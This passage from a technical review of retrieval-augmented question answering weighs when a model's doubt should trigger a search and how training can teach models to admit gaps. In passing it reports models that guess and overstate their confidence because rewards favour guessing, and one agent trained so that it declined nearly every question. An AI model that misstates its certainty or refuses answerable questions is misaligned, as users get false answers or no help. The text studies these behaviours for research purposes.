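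A simple change to the prompt would have the model write its best guess followed by a mark, as in (Bruce M. Mitchell, died on, 31 December 2020 UNCERTAIN). A program could then delete the marked guess before the search. The model's output would still contain the guess, so a developer could measure precision and recall directly. However, the guess would also stay in the model's context while it wrote the rest of the chain. A wrong date at the end of a triple would do little damage there, but a wrong bridge entity could make every later triple about the wrong person, and deleting the one marked guess wouldn't repair them.

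## Whether a model's doubt is a good signal for when to search

CoopRAG searches once for every question, even if the model has marked nothing as uncertain. The marks only change the query. Many other systems skip the search if the model seems sure of its answer. Confident errors are especially harmful in these systems, because the model never sees a document that could correct them.

Even a well-calibrated model's doubt can be a poor signal for when to search, because the benefit of searching also depends on what there is to find. Suppose a model is equally unsure of two film directors' dates of death, and only one of the directors has a Wikipedia article. Searching will probably help with that director, but for the other it may only return someone else's date of death.

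### A simple rule

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a search costs *c* on the same scale. The model's guess is right with probability *p*, and an answer written after a search is right with probability *a*. Guessing is then worth *p* on average and searching is worth *a* − *c*, so the system should search if

*p* < *a* − *c*

If *a* is 0.85 and *c* is 0.05, the system should search whenever the guess has less than an 80% chance of being right. The table shows what happens if the model's estimate of *p* is 0.15 too high and the system uses it without correction.

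| True *p* | Stated *p* | Should it search? | Does it search? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | Yes | No | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | Yes | No | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | No | No | 0 |

The system wrongly skips the search whenever the true chance is at least 0.65 but below 0.80. Searching and skipping are fairly close in value in these cases, so each mistake loses at most 0.15. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would avoid all of these mistakes.

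Overconfidence does much more harm when it affects only some answers. If the model's stated confidence is 95% for a guess that has a 30% chance of being right, skipping the search loses 0.50. A threshold high enough to trigger a search for that guess would trigger one for almost every question.

### Searches that spoil a right answer

The rule assumes that a search works equally well whether the guess was right or wrong. In practice, a model that already had the right answer is more likely to be right afterwards, though a misleading document can change its mind. Let *r* be the chance that a search corrects a wrong guess and *h* the chance that it spoils a right one. Searching then improves accuracy by (1 − *p*)*r* − *ph* on average, and it is worth the cost if

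*p* < (*r* − *c*) / (*r* + *h*)

The simple rule is the special case in which *r* is *a* and *h* is 1 − *a*.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, measured both effects by giving Alibaba's Qwen3-8B the same 1,997 trivia questions with passages from two sources. One was a small pool collected for each question, which usually contained the answer, and the other was an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The table shows the results with five passages. The last row is calculated from the others and assumes that *r* and *h* are the same at every level of confidence.

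| | Small pools | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without passages | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Accuracy with passages | 84.1% | 55.5% |
| Questions where passages corrected the answer | 33.7% | 14.7% |
| Questions where passages spoiled the answer | 3.7% | 13.2% |
| Search if *p* is below (for *c* = 0.05) | 0.85 | 0.48 |

A model that is 60% sure of its answer should therefore search the small pool but not Wikipedia, even though its doubt is the same in both cases.

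The share of spoiled answers also limits how much any measure of doubt can improve on constant searching. A system that always chose correctly whether to search would be right whenever either answer was right, so it would beat constant searching by exactly that share, which is 3.7 points for the pools and 13.2 for Wikipedia.

Dong and colleagues measured doubt by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. With a limit averaging two passages per question, using this score to decide when to search gained 5.1 points on Wikipedia and 1.1 in the pools over the best policy that ignored it. The score helped more widely when the limit was half a passage per question, improving accuracy in all seven combinations of model, questions and source, by 1.0 to 7.5 points.

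However, the signal only helped with deciding whether to search, not how much to read. Its AUROC for predicting whether a first passage would help or harm was 0.63 to 0.74, but for the step from one passage to five it was 0.44 to 0.58, about as good as guessing. Better calibration changed none of the decisions in the 50 cases that Dong and colleagues checked, because it didn't change the ranking.

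### FLARE's comparison of asked and measured doubt

Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of triggering a search in their 2023 paper on FLARE. In one, the prompt included examples of how to write a search command, and the model generated one when it needed information. In the other, low token probabilities triggered the search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match was 42.4 with model-generated commands and 51.0 with token probabilities.

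The two versions used different queries as well as different kinds of doubt, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of doubt. The first searched with a query the model wrote, and the second with a draft of the next sentence with the doubtful words removed. The query may explain most of the gap, because FLARE scored 48.8 even when it searched at every sentence, regardless of doubt, using the full draft.

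Another system in the comparison had the model write sub-questions and searched whenever the model wrote one. It scored 47.8 using examples written for this task, so a model that requests its own searches can come within about three points of FLARE if it has good examples.

The timing of searches mattered more on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require common sense, such as whether a pear would sink in water. A single search with the original question lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. FLARE's accuracy fell when it searched on more than half of the sentences. On 2WikiMultihopQA, searching on more than 60% of sentences didn't improve accuracy further, but didn't clearly reduce it.

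### Simple scores against purpose-built systems

In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison. They tested eight systems designed to decide when to search, including FLARE, and 27 general measures of uncertainty, such as token entropy and agreement among sampled answers. For each general measure, they trained a small classifier to decide from the score whether to search. All the tests used Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets.

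The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. The last two columns show the best method of each kind for each dataset.

| Dataset | Never search | Always search once | Best uncertainty measure | Best purpose-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 (0.81) | 49.6 (0.98) |
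| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 (0.96) | 29.8 (2.14) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 66.2 (0.28) | 66.6 (2.06) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 (0.98) | 45.6 (2.92) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 (0.99) | 43.8 (3.45) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 (0.99) | 14.0 (3.63) |

On the first three datasets, where each question needs only one fact, the simple measures did about as well as the purpose-built systems or better, with fewer searches. The case for using doubt is strongest on TriviaQA, where searching for every question lowered accuracy but searching for only the most doubtful 28% raised it. Picking the best of 27 measures after seeing the results makes the measures look slightly better than they are, since some of the small leads could be luck.

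Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the two groups as comparable on multi-hop questions, but the purpose-built systems scored 2.4 to 7.2 points higher. Their advantage seems to come from searching several times rather than from measuring the model's doubt well. IRCoT, which searches after each reasoning step without measuring confidence, scored 45.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA. DRAGIN, the best system on that dataset, scored 45.6, although its doubt signal was no better than chance at identifying the questions the model could answer from memory (AUROC 0.46).

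On multi-hop questions, the classifiers triggered a search almost every time, so the results were close to those of always searching. Searching is usually the right decision for these questions because each answer depends on several facts. In the previous section's worked example of 100 names, 16% of the names that the model left unmarked were wrong. If errors are independent, a chain of four unmarked names would be entirely right only about half the time, well below the 80% threshold. A version of CoopRAG that skipped the search whenever a chain had no marks would therefore skip far too often. For a four-name chain to reach the threshold, each unmarked name would need about a 95% chance of being right.

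### Confident errors and good documents

An earlier study, *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (2024), shows how the value of a model's doubt depends on the quality of the search. Ni, Bi and colleagues asked models to answer questions and state whether they were certain. GPT-4 was certain but wrong on 37% of NaturalQuestions items, and uncertain but right on only 5%. On HotpotQA, the figures were 39% and 6%. Most of the mismatch between certainty and accuracy was therefore overconfidence.

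They then gave the models one document per question, either always or only when the model was uncertain. The table shows accuracy on 500 NaturalQuestions items for three sources of documents. Without any documents, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) scored 46.8% and GPT-4 scored 59.2%.

| Source | Relevant documents | ChatGPT, always | ChatGPT, if uncertain | GPT-4, always | GPT-4, if uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
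| Word-matching search | 26% | 22.8% | 44.8% | 57.2% | 61.0% |
| Trained retriever | 61% | 50.6% | 49.0% | 69.8% | 62.2% |
| Documents known to hold the answer | 100% | 80.0% | 60.2% | 86.6% | 67.6% |

With the word-matching search, always supplying a document cut ChatGPT's accuracy by more than half, and supplying one only when the model expressed doubt avoided most of that loss. With perfect documents, this filter lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 19 points, because the model expressed no doubt about so many wrong answers that it received a document for only 13.6% of the questions.

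Ni and colleagues also tried prompts that discouraged overconfidence. One told the model it would be punished for claiming certainty about a wrong answer, and another asked it to explain its answer. With both prompts, GPT-4 requested documents for 33.2% of the questions. It scored 76.4% when those documents were perfect, 10 points less than when it always received perfect documents. The prompts also improved answers directly. GPT-4 scored 65.0% with both prompts and no documents, so comparing the filter under these prompts with constant searching under the ordinary prompt can make the filter look better than it is.

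### More recent models

Stated doubt is still somewhat informative in models from 2026. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 500 questions from each of the same six datasets. Each model gave a provisional answer and a confidence score, and the system searched if the score was below a threshold that had been set using other questions. The table shows averages over all models and datasets.

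| Policy | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 40.1 | 0 | 529 |
| Always search | 46.7 | 5.0 | 1,202 |
| Search if confidence is low | 48.3 | 4.0 | 1,540 |

Using doubt to decide when to search reduced the number of passages by a fifth, but the extra call to ask for confidence raised the total number of tokens by 28%. Doubt predicted, with an AUROC of 0.63, whether a search would improve the answer. A system that always chose the better of the answers from the first two policies would have scored 52.3.

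The 1.6-point lead of doubt-based searching over constant searching is weak evidence that a model's doubt is a good signal for when to search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-5.5 searched for every question under both policies, yet the policy that asked for its confidence scored 1.5 points higher. Skipped searches can't have caused that difference, so it must come from chance or from small differences in how the two policies ran. Only three of the 18 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant difference, and one favoured constant searching.

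The thresholds also show how overconfident the models were. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the best threshold was 1.0, so the system searched unless the model's stated confidence was 100%. Gemini's stated confidence averaged 87.5%, but only 37.5% of its answers passed the strict exact-match test.

*When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a system for models that reason at length, stated uncertainty was the most useful of the signals that triggered a search. Removing it lowered F1 by 2.8 points. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) instead trains predictors on the gain from searching, not on whether the answer is right. This fits the decision better, since a search can't always fix a doubtful answer.

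### Counting names in the training data

A system can also ignore the model's doubt and check whether its training data gave it a chance to learn the fact. *QuCo-RAG*, a paper from December 2025, describes a system that makes two checks:

1. Before the model answers, the system counts how often the names in the question appear in the training text. If the average is below 1,000, it searches with the question.
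2. After each sentence, a small model extracts the facts as triples. If the head and tail of a triple never appear within the same 1,000 tokens of training text, the system searches with the head and the relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

In the film question, "Bruce M. Mitchell" and "31 December 2020" would presumably never appear together, so the system would search for Mitchell's date of death. The query would leave out the false date, just as it would if the model had marked the date as uncertain, but the model wouldn't have to doubt the date first.

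The main tests used OLMo 2, a family of models with a public training set of about 4 trillion tokens. The table shows exact-match scores on 1,000 questions from each dataset for the smallest and largest models tested.

| System | 2WikiMultihopQA, 7B | 2WikiMultihopQA, 32B | HotpotQA, 7B | HotpotQA, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 20.1 | 33.3 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| One search for every question | 23.7 | 37.4 | 29.7 | 29.5 |
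| FLARE | 22.9 | 32.0 | 20.3 | 28.3 |
| QuCo-RAG | 32.7 | 46.8 | 35.3 | 41.6 |

QuCo-RAG beat the best competing system by 5.3 to 12.0 points across the three model sizes and two datasets. FLARE did worse than a single search every time, which suggests that its good results with an older OpenAI model don't carry over to every model.

With the 7-billion-parameter model on 2WikiMultihopQA, the first check alone scored 27.6 and triggered a search on about three-quarters of the questions. Searching on every question scored 23.7, so the counts identified some questions that were better answered without a search. Adding the second check raised the score by 5.1 points but increased searches from 0.76 to 2.61 per question.

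Counting was most useful for rare names. When the names in a question appeared no more than ten times in the training text, QuCo-RAG beat the model without search by 10 to 17 points, while FLARE and DRAGIN barely beat it. The paper concludes that models can't recognise their own uncertainty about such names. But FLARE and DRAGIN did search on these questions, so bad queries may partly explain their results.

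Most developers don't publish their training data, but the counts from OLMo 2's data also worked for other companies' models. Compared with a single search, using these counts raised exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA from 60.0 to 64.6 for GPT-4.1 and from 51.0 to 59.7 for GPT-5-chat. This probably works because large training sets include many of the same web pages.

The second check can miss errors about how two names are related. If a model names a film's lead actor as its director, the film and the actor will appear together in many documents, and the false statement will pass. The check can also flag true statements, because it looks for exact wording. Yvan Chiffre's correct date of death might fail if the training text has the date in another format. Counts from the training text also can't confirm a fact that is newer than that text.

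*QuCo-RAG* argues that such false alarms are acceptable because a needless search causes only a slight delay, while a missed error gives the user a wrong answer. This is a good argument if the documents seldom mislead the model. In Dong and colleagues' Wikipedia test, however, searching introduced nearly as many wrong answers as it corrected.

### Agents that search too much or too little

Many recent systems let the model choose when to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models on 400 multiple-choice questions, some about well-known facts and some about news from after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on over 90% of the news questions and 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions and often declined to answer instead.

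The first two models look excellent, but these questions were at the extremes of what a model could answer without searching. Wording that pointed to a recent date also prompted some of the searches. A score that rewards searching on news questions fell from about 0.72 to below 0.60 for both models when that wording was removed. A question about when a silent-film director died has no such cue, so a model might not search even if it can't answer correctly.

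Models trained to search can end up searching for nearly everything. *SAAS* (2026) looked at questions that a model could answer without searching. Agents trained with two earlier methods searched on 99.9% and 100% of these questions, and the paper's own method reduced this to 45.9%.

Some models call tools too rarely and others too often, and the same model can err in either direction depending on the task. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that in arithmetic tests, Llama 3.2 3B failed to call a tool it needed in 39.0% of cases, while Qwen3-8B called one needlessly in 38.2%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B's more common error was failing to call a tool it needed.

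A model may make worse decisions about when to search than its internal information would allow. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a probe could detect from a model's activations whether a task needed a tool, even in models that failed to determine this when prompted to reason about it before acting. *MetaRAG* (2026) tries to improve the decision by training a model to search when it predicts that it can't yet answer. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this gave an average accuracy of 41.7% with 1.60 searches per question, compared with 35.7% and 2.15 searches when the model was instead rewarded for confident search queries. This suggests that a model's confidence in its query is a poor signal of whether it still needs to search.

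Searching also can't help if a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Adding search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the share of responses that correctly withheld an answer fell from about 54% to 48%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, so the effect on the other eight was modest.

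Tokens per correct response rose more clearly. Xie and colleagues counted each input token as a quarter of a token and each search as 500, and the average doubled from 382 to 765. When they let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, but token use kept rising. A model should have a low *p* for both an obscure fact and an unknowable one, so it can't use doubt alone to decide when to give up.

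### What changes when searching gets cheaper

Lowering *c* makes searching worthwhile on more questions, but not necessarily on all of them. In the simple example, reducing *c* to zero would raise the threshold only from 0.80 to 0.85. With the figures from Dong and colleagues, it would rise from 0.85 to 0.91 for the small pools and from 0.48 to 0.57 for Wikipedia. Searching on every question is best only if *c* is low and searching seldom turns a right answer into a wrong one. Better retrievers, and models that are better at ignoring irrelevant documents, would therefore strengthen the case for constant searching more than lowering *c* would.

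When searching is fast, checking for doubt can also take longer than the search itself. In Dong and colleagues' trivia test, fetching a passage took 18 milliseconds, but having Qwen3-8B write a provisional answer to measure its confidence took 107. Fetching and reading one Wikipedia passage and then answering took 132 milliseconds in total. A system that checks first would have to skip the search on about 81% of questions to be as fast as one that always reads a passage. Such a check saves time only if the model can answer most questions from memory, or if a search is slow, as when an agent has to read dozens of pages.

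CoopRAG's marks avoid most of this extra computation because the model has to write the chain anyway. Using them only to shape the query is also safer, because the system still retrieves documents when the model is confidently wrong.

A model's doubt could also be useful after the search, when the model has to choose between its memory and a document that disagrees. Ni and colleagues found that models relied more on documents when they were less certain. But the models also often followed documents in which the researchers had replaced the correct answer with "Tom", so a developer can't count on a confident model to reject a bad document.

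## Training models to admit a gap

If a model leaves too many wrong names unmarked, a developer can reword the prompt or train the model to behave differently. In most research on such training, the model learns to decline a whole question. CoopRAG's model instead has to leave one name blank and continue with the rest of the chain.

### Why a guess beats a blank

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than declining to answer. Suppose a model is asked for 1,000 obscure dates of death and has a 2% chance of getting each one right. Guessing every time would score about 20 points and produce about 980 false statements, while declining every time would score zero and produce none.

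A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average, which is better than zero only if

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

The table shows what this means for a model that is 60% likely to be right that Yvan Chiffre directed a film.

| Penalty *k* | Answer only if *p* is above | Average score for answering at *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
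| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The earlier rule of thumb for search queries is the same formula, where *k* is the harm from a wrong name divided by the benefit of a right one.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses this argument to explain why models still make things up after developers have trained them not to. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores better than "I don't know".

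The argument is about scores, so it doesn't prove that training makes models guess. OpenAI accepts in its plain-language summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. But in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward, the test score is often the reward itself. In *EchoSpec* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to search, using a common method that rewards only right answers. They then asked it questions whose supporting evidence they had deleted. The share of these questions that the model declined to answer fell from 47% before training to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run, within 100 training steps.

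### Telling the model what a mistake costs

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that each test question state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describes an experiment in which four leading models from late 2025 each answered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. As a safeguard, the researchers then had each model answer every question twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. The table shows the results without a stated penalty, in percent. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

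| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who compared models by accuracy alone would reject it. When each wrong answer was penalized by one point, the safeguard improved every score.

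Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard. With a one-point penalty, explaining the scoring in the prompt raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. CoopRAG's prompt could also state the penalty for a wrong name, which would probably change how often a model marks a step as uncertain. The model might still write too many wrong names if it overestimates its chance of being right.

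Other researchers emphasize other causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on how reliable users find chatbots, presents two alternatives alongside the scoring argument. One is a 2024 proof that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. The other is that developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. If so, a model could keep guessing even after every benchmark introduced a penalty.

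The proof does not rule out marking. No model can know everything, but OpenAI argues in its summary that hallucinations are still avoidable because a model can decline to answer. In practice, it is difficult to get a model to decline the right questions.

### A token for "I don't know"

The training method closest to uncertainty marking comes from Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*. They added a new token, [IDK], to a model's vocabulary and continued its ordinary training on a billion tokens of general text. Usually, such training pushes the model to give all its probability to the word that actually comes next. Cohen and colleagues moved part of that target to [IDK] whenever the model's top choice was wrong. The part they moved was

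λ = ½ × (1 − *p*<sub>correct</sub> / *p*<sub>top</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>correct</sub> is the probability the model gave to the correct token and *p*<sub>top</sub> is the probability it gave to its most probable token. Suppose the text gives 1952 as the year Bruce M. Mitchell died, and the model gives 10% to "1952" and 40% to "2020", treating each year as one token. Then λ is 0.375, so the training target is 62.5% "1952" and 37.5% [IDK]. If the model's most probable token is correct, λ is zero, and an extra term in the loss penalises any probability it gives to [IDK].

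The correct word always keeps at least half of the target probability, but [IDK] can still become the model's top choice. Because [IDK] is the same for every obscure director while the right year varies, a model can learn to use [IDK] for them without learning any of their dates.

Cohen and colleagues call λ an "uncertainty factor", but it is largest when the model strongly prefers a wrong word. If the model assigns 5% probability to its top choice of year and 4% to the correct year, λ is only 0.1. This may be useful, since a prompt for uncertainty marks is most likely to miss confident errors. But training can reduce these errors only if something in the model's activations distinguishes them from confident correct answers.

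The table shows results for Mistral 7B on sentences with a missing ending, such as "Paris is the capital of". The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Dataset | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 | 65.5 | 28.8 | 8.5 |
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 | 16.5 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 19.7 |
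| PopQA | 35.5 | 20.5 | 64.5 | 5.7 |

On TriviaQA, the training removed more than half of the wrong answers without reducing the number of right ones. On PopQA, it removed over 90% of the wrong answers but also 42% of the right ones. Much of the reduction in wrong answers was possible without training. Semantic entropy, which compares several sampled answers, left about 24% wrong on TriviaQA with slightly more right answers, but the trained model has the advantage of needing only one attempt.

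The method failed on the two smallest models tested (70 and 160 million parameters), which stopped giving most of the right answers they had given before. Results improved steadily with size, but the largest model had only 7 billion parameters.

The training may also teach the model to use [IDK] when it is unsure only of the wording, because the loss treats any unexpected word as an error. FLARE's token probabilities have the same weakness.

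### Teaching a model to answer "I am unsure"

A simpler approach is to find out what a model doesn't know and train it to admit this. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfRAG*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B:

1. They generated questions about single facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, covering both well-known and obscure subjects.
2. The model answered each question, and a larger Llama model checked the answer.
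3. If the answer was right, it became the training target. If not, the target was "I am unsure about the answer".
4. They fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 of these examples, with the instruction "Answer only if you are confident" in the prompt.

They named the result ConfQA. The table shows the percentages of right, wrong and missing answers before and after training. CRAG is a set of factual questions, some of which require reasoning.

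| Dataset | Right | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 52.0 → 31.5 | 26.0 → 5.2 | 22.0 → 63.3 |
| IMDb (films) | 44.8 → 32.5 | 21.0 → 4.2 | 34.2 → 63.3 |
| CRAG | 58.7 → 39.4 | 25.7 → 4.4 | 15.6 → 56.2 |
| SimpleQA | 20.0 → 4.9 | 35.9 → 2.1 | 44.1 → 93.1 |

The training used only DBpedia questions, but wrong answers fell to about 5% or less on all four datasets. Without training, the instruction had little effect. On SimpleQA, it lowered wrong answers from 35.9% to 35.2%.

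The model kept 73% of its correct answers on IMDb but only about 25% on SimpleQA. So it learned to decline questions on new subjects too, but it was less good at recognising what it knew there.

ConfRAG uses ConfQA's refusals to decide when to search. It starts searching at once but stops if ConfQA gives an answer. Huang and colleagues report that this was about as accurate on CRAG as always searching, and that it cut the typical response time by more than 600 milliseconds. They also report accuracy above 95%, but that figure assumes that every search leads to a right answer, so it is just 100% minus the percentage of questions ConfQA answers wrongly.

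The ConfQA paper's figures for needless searches are also optimistic. It reports 75.8% precision for refusals on DBpedia, meaning the original model would have failed on 75.8% of the questions ConfQA declined. But the paper calculates this from totals rather than question by question, which gives the highest possible value. If the original model also got wrong the questions ConfQA still gets wrong, precision is at most about 68%. On SimpleQA, the reported precision is 85.9%, compared with 80% for declining every question.

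The choice of training examples mattered. An earlier method kept an answer as the target only if the model gave it consistently. This cut wrong answers on SimpleQA to 0.2%, but left only 0.6% of the answers right. Being as strict with uncertainty marks would remove nearly every name the model could contribute to the query.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model doesn't have to choose between answering and declining if it can give an answer with a reliable probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with reinforcement learning. The model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

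*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score described earlier, here used as a penalty.

Suppose the answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 95%, its average reward is −0.33. If it states 30%, its average reward is 0.09, the highest it can get with that answer. In general, a model that states its true probability *p* earns

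*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>

on average. This rises with *p*, so the model also has an incentive to choose the answer most likely to be right.

Some confidence scores lack this second property. With the logarithmic score, another standard measure, the same model would earn about −0.31 for giving its best answer and honestly stating 30% confidence, but it could earn zero by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

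Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for two-thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. The table compares their reward with a reward for right answers only. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, others | ECE | AUROC |
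|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The confidence reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA and reduced accuracy by less than one point. When the model was trained for right answers only, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On the other datasets, the confidence reward produced much better calibration than the reward for right answers only, but calibration was still seven times worse than on HotpotQA. The model ranked answers almost as well there as on HotpotQA, and ranking matters more than calibration for choosing what to mark. But an AUROC of 0.68 is well below what Yona and colleagues found necessary to remove errors without losing many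 right answers.

This test is relevant to filling gaps because it removes paragraphs, and a search may likewise miss the document with the answer. CoopRAG could use a confidence score to leave a value blank after the search when the score is low. But Damani and colleagues trained the model to give one score for the final answer, not one for each name in the chain.

*DualStake* (2026) compared a model's confidence that the evidence was sufficient with its confidence in the answer on eight sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, confidence in the evidence was slightly better calibrated (average ECE was 0.56, compared with 0.63 for the answer) but no better for ranking (AUROC was below 0.6 for both).

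### Rewarding search agents for declining

One way to discourage guessing is to give a search agent a small reward for declining to answer. With a reward of 0.05 for declining and 1 for a right answer, an agent should decline only if its chance of being right is below 5%. But when Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B from scratch with this reward in *To Answer or to Abstain*, it declined 99.9% of questions and got none right.

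The training method may explain this collapse. It compares several attempts at the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. An untrained agent searches badly, so most of its attempts fail. If seven attempts score zero and the eighth earns even a small reward for declining, training strengthens only declining. The agent can then stop searching before it has learned to search well.

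Starting from a model that had already learned to search from 5,000 worked examples prevented the collapse. Zhang and colleagues also varied the reward by question. They first measured how often a version that never declined got each question right, *p*, and then set the reward for declining to

1 − *p*<sup>γ</sup>

The reward falls as the exponent γ, called the "courage" factor, approaches zero. With γ at 0.2, declining earns a higher reward than answering does, but only on questions that the agent gets right less than about a quarter of the time. A further adjustment lowers the reward if the agent declines more often than expected and raises it if the agent declines less often. The table shows averages for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, with wrong answers calculated from the other columns.

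| Reward for declining | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% |
| Varied by question (γ = 0.2) | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

The varied reward reduced wrong answers by 15.7 points and right answers by 2.3 points. The fixed reward of 0.2 reduced wrong answers by about as much, but it reduced right answers by 6.4 points. These are good results on the multi-hop datasets that CoopRAG also uses, though they come from one small model.

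Zhang and colleagues instead added unanswerable questions to the training data. When these made up 30% of the questions, the agent trained from scratch declined to answer 52.2% of the time in testing, while the agent that could already search declined only 1.8% of the time. The effect of such data evidently depends heavily on what the model could already do.

They also warn that their method could make an agent decline more questions about subjects its training data covers poorly, such as minority cultures. Users asking these questions would get fewer false answers but also less help.

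### What reasoning training does to refusals

Training a model to reason better can make it less likely to decline questions it can't answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning versions declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. This happened even in mathematics and science, which reasoning training focuses on. Letting the models reason longer generally raised accuracy but made them decline less often.

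Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models with published versions from each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning for right answers, reduced the rate of correct refusals. This fits the incentive argument and the later result in *EchoSpec*. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than small ones, and Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters performed almost the same. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and the model that judged the responses agreed with human labels only 88% of the time.

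Reasoning models seem to recognize when a question has no answer, even when they don't admit it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reports that they represent this internally. If they also represent when they are missing a fact, training could use that signal. But a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025) leaves open whether a model can learn to decline in a way that generalizes to all tasks and subjects.

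### Training marks on single names

The methods of Huang, Damani, Zhang and their colleagues deal with whole answers. Only Cohen and colleagues trained a model to write a token in place of a single word, and they tested it on sentences with one gap at the end, not on reasoning chains. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker when it was unsure of a fact. MASKSEARCH trains a model to fill gaps but not to leave them.

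ConfQA's training method would be fairly easy to adapt. Each of its training questions asks for one fact about one subject, which is like a triple with a missing tail. A developer could have a model write chains for the training questions in 2WikiMultihopQA, compare each name with the reference triples, and replace the wrong names with UNCERTAIN to create training examples. The main risk is that the model would use UNCERTAIN too often on unfamiliar subjects, as ConfQA declined to answer too often on SimpleQA.

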